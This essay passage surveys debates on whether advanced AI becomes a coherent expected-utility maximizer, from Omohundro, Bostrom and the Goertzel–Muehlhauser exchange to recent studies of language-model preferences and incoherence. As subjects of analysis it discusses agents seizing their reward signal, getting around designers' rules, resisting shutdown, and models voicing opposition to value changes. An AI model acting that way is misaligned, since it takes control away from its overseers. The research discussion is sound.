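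Omohundro had explained why in 2008. He granted that competition and natural selection make agents more rational, but only by putting pressure on flaws that somebody is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would look for every possible flaw in itself, including those that no rival had discovered. In his 2007 talk he gave the example of a bird that attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours a day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers, so evolution had not corrected this weakness. A machine that examined its own design could find such a weakness before encountering a situation that exposed it.

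So Goertzel misread the argument. But Omohundro had said that the AI will remove its irrationalities if doing so "is not too expensive in terms of resources", and competition greatly affects whether that condition is met.

Suppose an agent will pay $1 to trade A for B, $1 to trade B for C, and $1 to trade C for A. After each round it has what it started with and is $3 poorer. If a trader takes it through one round on 1% of days, it loses an average of 3 cents a day. A $100 repair would take about 3,333 days, or just over nine years, to pay for itself, so an agent that expects to be replaced in five years should leave the flaw alone. If the trader notices the flaw and comes back every day, the agent loses $3 a day and the same repair pays for itself in 34 days. Competition makes the repair pay for itself about a hundred times faster in this example, though Omohundro's argument doesn't depend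 on competition.

Cheap precautions further reduce the agent's incentive to repair its circular preferences. For $1, the agent could adopt a rule of making only one trade per meeting. If it meets the trader on 1% of days, the rule saves an average of 2 cents a day and pays for itself in 50 days. The full repair would then save only one more cent a day and take 10,000 days, more than 27 years, to pay for itself. The agent would sensibly keep its circular preferences and follow the rule, which makes it less exploitable without giving it a utility function.

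Even an agent that makes the full repair has to choose which preference to reverse. If it stops preferring A to C, its favourite becomes C. Reversing one of the other two would make A or B its favourite. The theorem requires only that the result be consistent, so an AI that begins with muddled goals could end up maximizing any of several things. Its goals could therefore drift as Goertzel expected, at least until they are consistent, but this gives no reason to think that they would drift towards sensible ones.

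A mindplex is harder to assess. Omohundro noted in 2008 that a collective is often irrational as a whole because its parts each rationally pursue different ends. A mindplex would have many vulnerabilities, but someone or something within it would have to be able to repair the whole.

### Rational within its means

Like Horvitz, Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, weighed the benefit of further thought against the computing resources it would use. He argued that thinking about how much to think eventually stops, because at some point acting has higher expected utility than thinking further.

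In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) later calculated that finding the best action by the straightforward method takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps, where N is the number of moves, S the number of possible sensory inputs and A the number of possible actions. With ten inputs and ten actions, planning ten moves takes about 10^21 steps. He therefore studied "rationally shaped" systems, which approximate the fully rational action as well as their resources allow. As resources grow, he argued, the best design progresses from fixed reactions through learning and deliberation to self-improvement. He found that sufficiently powerful systems of this kind still have all the troublesome drives, and that weaker ones have a reason to gain resources until they can act on those drives.

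This is a better answer to Goertzel than anything Muehlhauser wrote in 2012, but it assumes that the system makes the best possible use of its resources. Goertzel was doubtful about the systems engineers actually build, which fall well short of that. Omohundro would reply that they will improve. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he called rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that redesign themselves.

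The argument that self-improvement will make AIs rational assumes that they will choose to improve themselves. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to do so would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved successor, for much the same reasons that people fear advanced AI. Omohundro had seen part of this problem in 2008, when he warned that a self-modification that subtly changed a machine's goals could be disastrous by its current standards. He concluded that the machine would study itself carefully before going ahead. Salib concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. If an AI can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, its drive to protect those goals works against its drive to improve, and self-improvement may stop before it makes the AI rational.

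### "A wide range" of goals

On 11 April Muehlhauser said he preferred a newer version of the argument, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent a mind is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals, such as self-preservation, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

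Goertzel allowed that the orthogonality thesis might be true, but asked who cared about possibility "in principle". His Interdependency Thesis was that in practice an AI's level of intelligence will be closely correlated with its likely goals. The two theses are compatible, because Bostrom was describing which minds are possible. Bostrom said in a footnote that his thesis did not make it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He also allowed some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

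Bostrom had gone further, though, and claimed that a superintelligence that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. Goertzel fairly complained that Bostrom gave no evidence for this, but his own argument was no better. He suggested that because calculating pi is simple and doesn't require superintelligence, a superintelligence with that goal would probably end up with a less idiotic one. But even a simple goal can have no limit. There are always more digits of pi to calculate, and calculating them faster takes better computers.

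He objected more carefully to the convergence thesis. He agreed that some subgoals help with a wide range of final goals, but denied that the AIs people build would therefore be likely to adopt them. Suppose that acquiring more computers would help with 900 out of 1,000 possible final goals. An AI with a goal picked at random would have a 90% chance of having a reason to acquire them. But engineers don't pick goals at random, and they might choose only from the other 100, such as "finish today's deliveries with the vans provided". Goertzel had made the same point in 2010 to Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. She had argued that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly, and he replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind.

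Muehlhauser replied on 19 April that systems are intelligent because they plan how to achieve their final goals, while simpler systems follow fixed rules. He argued that if certain subgoals would help, a good planner will find them. Designers might add rules against pursuing those subgoals, but he thought a superhuman AI would realize it could achieve more by getting around the rules. The next day Goertzel called Bostrom's phrase "wide range" somewhat weaselly. He would have been more willing to accept the inference if Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals and situations, but he would then have rejected the premise.

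Bostrom had used stronger wording in the sentence introducing the thesis, where he wrote that some objectives are useful for achieving "almost any final goal". By Goertzel's account, the inference is acceptable with this wording, and the disagreement is instead about the premise. Neither man then checked actual goals to see how many the premise covers.

Muehlhauser's point about planning does explain how an AI would come to pursue a useful subgoal without natural selection. The point is strongest when the AI's goal gives it no reason to respect a restriction. If the delivery AI's goal includes using only the vans provided, stealing a van no longer helps achieve it. Omohundro had accepted this in 2007, saying that agents will follow the drives "unless there is an explicit payoff for them not to". The remaining dispute is whether designers can write such restrictions into the goal correctly.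 Muehlhauser thought they almost certainly would not, because what people want is complex and people are confused about it.

### The dog's view of its owner

Muehlhauser also proposed replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", roughly an agent's ability to shape the world according to its preferences across a very broad range of preferences and environments. A machine with a great deal of optimization power and the final goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would simply be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary.

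Goertzel found this naive. He wrote that a dog might view a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog would be partly right, but it would fail to understand most of what people do. He expected human concepts such as optimization to likewise fail to explain most of a superhuman mind's behaviour.

The comparison supports Muehlhauser's position more than Goertzel seems to have noticed. A dog that thinks of people as eaters will never understand a railway, but it can correctly predict that they will guard their dinner. Similarly, a theory could leave out nearly everything about a superhuman mind and still correctly predict that it would resist being switched off. Goertzel would need a reason to think the theory is wrong about that particular prediction.

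On 1 May, Muehlhauser wrote that the dialogue had reached diminishing returns. On whether advanced systems would come to behave as optimizers, he only referred readers to Omohundro's 2007 paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Goertzel, who had the last word, thought that people at the institute held strong intuitions but produced arguments for much weaker conclusions. He admitted to the same fault. He felt strongly that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would be benevolent if properly raised, but he could only argue that both were plausible.

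### Learning from machines that nobody can build

Muehlhauser gave a fuller reply in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), written with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. "Exploratory engineering" is Eric Drexler's term for studying what physics allows before anyone can build it. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before engineers made them, and scientists worked out much of spaceflight before the first satellite. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to foresee the hazards of AI in the same way, by studying the mathematical structure of broad classes of agents. They conceded that some experts did not think approximating AIXI was a fruitful path to human-level AI, and that their models might never lead to useful designs.

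They also stopped using the original AIXI for this kind of study because it is uncomputable. Instead, they used finite variants, which assume an environment with a finite amount of information, and stressed that the results did not depend on infinite computation. This addresses one of Goertzel's January complaints, but not the question of how much computation is needed.

The main hazard they reported was that an agent may seize its own reward signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave theoretical agents access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent control its own inputs. They compared agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. The reward-seeker uses the box to give itself the highest reward, much as rats in the 1950s kept pressing a lever wired to the reward circuits of their brains. Only the knowledge-seeker behaves entirely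 as intended, because it learns nothing from inputs it has made up itself. Daniel Dewey similarly concluded that agents that depend on people for their rewards will try to replace those people with a mechanism that rewards them more reliably.

Researchers have proposed remedies for both hazards. Dewey suggested agents that learn what to value from evidence about people's preferences. Hibbard suggested defining an agent's utility in terms of its internal model of the world, so that it gains nothing by tampering with its senses. He noted in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this requires an accurate model, but thought that an agent without one would have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

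These results are about a somewhat different machine from the one in the 2012 dialogue. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a Singularity Institute paper, explicitly set reward-maximizers aside and discussed advanced AI that would value states of the world. It suggested that reward-maximizers might never become superintelligent, because they do not model themselves and so cannot protect or improve their own hardware. A proof that reward-maximizers seize their rewards therefore does not show that an AI that values states of the world would protect its goals or acquire resources.

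The prediction about rewards can apply to a real system that differs from AIXI in most respects, but the system must choose actions for the reward they will bring, which is different from having habits shaped by past rewards. Its model of the world must also represent the reward signal as something its actions can change, and an action that changes the signal must be available. The Pac-Man player described earlier doesn't meet this last condition, because no move in the maze changes how the game awards points.

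The agent also has to plan far enough ahead to expect a gain from taking over its reward signal. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its job. Taking over the signal would require 50 steps with no reward, after which it would receive 1 per step. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead expects 60 from working and 50 from the takeover, so it works. An agent that plans 200 steps ahead expects 120 from working and 150 from the takeover, so it takes over. Limited computing power protects the designers in the first case, as Goertzel might have hoped. But the two agents could run the same program on different computers, and testing the one on the slower computer would not reveal that the other would take over.

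Other idealizations can make the model's predictions wrong. AIXI remembers its whole history perfectly, while a real machine's memory is physical and can be altered by other things. Muehlhauser and Hibbard cited another result by Orseau and Ring, who showed that in some such situations the simplest agent that acts at random can outperform the most intelligent agent that does not. For example, an agent might be in a room with two doors, one of them locked, where something wipes its memory after every attempt to leave. If a deterministic agent tries the locked door first, it will choose that door forever. An agent that tosses a coin gets out after two attempts on average.

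## Theorems and tests since the dialogue, 2013 to 2026

Goertzel went on to work on the problem he had raised, that no real mind could meet Cox's conditions. At the AGI-13 conference in Beijing in the summer of 2013, he presented a paper whose title states its thesis, *Probability Theory Ensues from Assumptions of Approximate Consistency*. If approximate consistency is enough, his objection is much weaker. The topic list for *Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), IEET's interview about the paper, describes probability theory as "a key tool" for building advanced, rational AGI, eighteen months after Goertzel had called Cox's argument irrelevant to reality.

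But a system that is nearly consistent at each step can still end up far from the right answer. If every step in a chain of inference may be off by 1%, the result after 50 steps may be 64% too high or 39% too low. A theorem of this form also assumes a reasoner that is already nearly consistent. It does not show whether a machine with a fixed amount of computing power should spend it on becoming consistent, which is what Goertzel had asked on the AGI mailing list.

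Davis (2013) objected more broadly in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that theorems like Cox's and de Finetti's show only that some probabilistic model exists, not that a useful one does. The table of more than a billion numbers for thirty facts about a kitchen is such a model, but nobody could fill it in.

### Prices that no fast trader can beat

The most substantial theorem about limited reasoners appeared in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which came from the institute Goertzel had been arguing with. The paper presented a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

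Like de Finetti, they treat probabilities as prices, here of shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. Each day a slow theorem-prover publishes more results, the program announces new prices, and traders respond. The traders are also programs, and they must compute their trades in polynomial time, meaning the computation for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They may risk only a finite loss. The program satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits.

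Suppose the program always prices a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 25 cents. A trader who sells these shares pays out $1 on about one digit in ten, so it can keep making an average profit of 15 cents per share. To satisfy the criterion, the program must lower its price towards 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. It can do this without calculating them. The program also can't keep pricing contradictory statements at 60 cents each if a fast trader can recognize such pairs, because the trader would sell both for $1.20 and never owe more than $1.

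Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a weaker form of the Dutch book condition. De Finetti's version forbids every Dutch book, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to find, while theirs forbids only unlimited profits for traders that compute efficiently. They proved that a program satisfying the criterion becomes fully consistent in the limit and learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before the theorem-prover confirms them. Their algorithm is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction.

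However, the theorem doesn't identify the best use of a fixed computing budget. It concerns long-run behavior, and Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that changing the prices on a finite number of days does not affect whether a program satisfies the criterion, so a program could output arbitrary prices for its first billion days and still satisfy it. The researchers acknowledged that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, that its guarantees give little information about how soon it will improve, and that it does not "think about what to think about". The theorem doesn't supply the mechanism for directing thought that Goertzel complained in 2005 was missing from probability theory.

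### Is it worth becoming unexploitable?

Omohundro had argued that an AI will remove its vulnerabilities and so come to act as if it maximizes expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined a version of this argument that relies on four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
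- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble that offers a chance of A to the same gamble with B in place of A.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that theorems of this kind do not cover exploitation. A separate argument is needed to show, for each axiom, that an agent that violates it can be led into a guaranteed loss.

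Bales found that nobody had done this for continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This violates continuity and may be unwise, but the agent does lower its risk for the penny. The gap matters little in practice since, as Bales suggests, a researcher could assume continuity to keep the model simple. Thornley also rejects the argument for completeness, although Bales suspects that it works when the aim is to predict behaviour.

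Bales's second objection is closer to Goertzel's concerns. He doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation completely, because avoiding it has drawbacks and the benefits are smaller than they look. His example is a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are therefore circular, even though each member's can be consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards vote this way, presumably because exploitation is rare or voting has other advantages. The example suggests that a collective such as Goertzel's mindplex could survive competition without becoming consistent as a whole.

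Circular preferences harm an AI only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Somebody who wants to take advantage of the AI can also lie to it, threaten it or trade on better knowledge of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect it from any of these. Understanding the stock market might be a better use of the effort needed to satisfy the axioms.

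Maximizing expected utility also takes computing power, even for a machine that doesn't calculate expected utilities explicitly, because always acting as if it had done the calculation would require solving the same problem somehow. Bales does not think this is decisive, because an AI could use a coarser model of the world or an approximation. He expects pressure towards approximating an expected-utility maximizer, especially in common situations and those where exploitation is a serious risk. Muehlhauser could accept that claim, but it is much weaker than predicting that the AI will end up close to the ideal.

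Even an AI that does maximize expected utility may be hard to predict. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but it may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, in which case each trade got it what it wanted. Bales argues that any behaviour fits some utility function, so the theory predicts nothing until somebody restricts what the agent might value.

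This supports Goertzel's reply to Bostrom that the goals of the AIs people actually build matter more than the range of possible goals. Omohundro's chess robot could maximize expected utility whether its goal was only to win this afternoon's game or to win as many games as possible, but it would have much less reason to acquire computers with the first goal.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

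Researchers can now test some of these ideas on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 of them on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

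They then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some randomness in the answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time. This largely avoids the problem with the fruit, because the researchers fixed the descriptions in advance and one set of utilities had to account for all the choices.

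The utilities described larger models' preferences more accurately. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences in less than 1% of the groups of three outcomes they checked, compared with the 25% that random choice would produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. The researchers then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

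This is evidence for Muehlhauser's side, since nobody designed the models to have consistent preferences over parrots and paintings. But the models mostly answered short questions about hypothetical outcomes, and ranking outcomes consistently is different from working to bring them about. Larger models expressed more opposition to having their values changed, but Mazeika and colleagues said that this did not show present models actively resisting such changes. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not say that they had no preference, although inconsistent answers could still reveal this.

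One of their results suggests a vulnerability. When they asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and larger sums later, hyperbolic discounting described the choices better as models got larger. In a simple version, a sum X due in t months is worth X / (1 + kt) now. With k = 0.2, $1,000 in 12 months is worth $294 and $1,200 in 15 months is worth $300, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately and the $1,200 is worth only $750, so it prefers the $1,000. An agent that kept applying this formula would pay a small fee to switch to the larger sum and another a year later to switch back. It could therefore be exploited over time even if its preferences were perfectly consistent on any given day.

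### Systematic errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined how models fail, including on longer tasks. They generally ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much the results differ from one another. They defined

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

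Suppose a model's code passes a test on 7 attempts out of 10. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the error-incoherence is 0.21 / (0.09 + 0.21), or 70%. With a single test, the measure equals the pass rate. A model that fails every time therefore scores 0 and counts as perfectly coherent, whether it is pursuing a goal of its own or can't do the task.

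The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficult questions tend to require longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. Answers with more than the median amount of reasoning had a larger random share of error than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

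The effect of model size was mixed. On a general-knowledge test, larger Qwen3 models made more systematic errors on easy questions and somewhat more random ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Goertzel had expected limited computing power to make a mind drift from its goals. In this simple setting, where the goal was the lowest point, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they improved more at heading for the goal than at reaching it reliably.

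Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One of their reasons is that almost none of the possible systems of this general kind optimize a fixed goal. This reasoning has the same weakness as Salamon's argument about a mind picked at random, because companies deliberately train their models to achieve things. Hägele and colleagues also warned that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, systematic error may come to dominate as the model improves. They believed that their own tasks had no meaningful problem of this kind, so the experiments provide little evidence about the case that worried Muehlhauser most.

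RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected to the measure of incoherence. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is random, so it counts as extremely incoherent, even though it makes hardly any errors and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively if it had one. In the comments, someone who appears to have co-written the study agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and wanted to revise the accompanying blog post. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions.

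The objection to the measure is convincing, because knowing what share of a model's errors is random does not show how dangerous the rest are. The results about longer tasks are still useful, and they are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model may rank outcomes consistently when it has to give a one-letter answer and still behave erratically over hundreds of steps. In that case, a utility function would describe its stated preferences much better than its behavior.

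### OpenCog Hyperon and the systems that overtook it

Today's leading AI systems descend from the language models in these studies, not from OpenCog or approximations of AIXI. The theory of ideal agents had some influence on how companies build them, since developers train the models to give high probability to the text that actually comes next, and then often use reinforcement learning to increase their expected reward. But nobody derived the networks from Bayes' rule or gave them the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues later found, which describe the finished models and played no part in their design. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against confusing the reward used in training with a model's own values.

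In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) contrasted two routes to AGI. Hutter and his students derive practical systems from a general theory. Most of the field builds increasingly powerful neural networks, sees what they can do, then looks for explanations. Goertzel placed his own work between the two, though closer to theory. The neural-network route produced the leading systems without the overall conception of a mind that he thought an AGI designer needed.

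By then he had also moved towards Muehlhauser's position on approximation. He still called agents such as AIXItl "physically infeasible", but now described approximating them as "a worthwhile approach to practical AGI design". He had in mind practical systems that would seek reward step by step, using sampling and inference to choose their actions. In January 2012, he had considered work that approximated AIXI unlikely to lead to powerful AGI.

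The same paper introduces OpenCog Hyperon, a new version of OpenCog. Goertzel describes its main methods, including logical inference, program learning and the allocation of attention, as searches for combinations that maximize some function. This is surprising, because he had doubted that advanced minds would behave as maximizers. However, he gives the system as a whole several broad goals, such as joy, growth and choice, and denies that any single number can measure intelligence. He still holds that a mind with limited resources relies heavily on cognitive synergy.

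OpenCog and its two predecessors, Webmind and Novamente, contributed to some specialized applications. Goertzel says he ran his AGI experiments with them more to understand the problem than to get impressive practical results. The experiments therefore don't show whether his mixture of methods would beat a closer approximation of the Bayesian ideal on the same computer.

OpenCog's logic, PLN, becomes more Bayesian as its information improves. *PLN and NARS* (2024) compares it with Pei Wang's NARS, which does not start from probability theory. When PLN's estimates of how common things are, such as hikers among a shop's customers, are very uncertain, multiplying each conclusion's strength by its confidence often gives almost the same number in both systems. When those estimates are more certain, the match disappears and some of PLN's main forms of inference become "strongly Bayesian".
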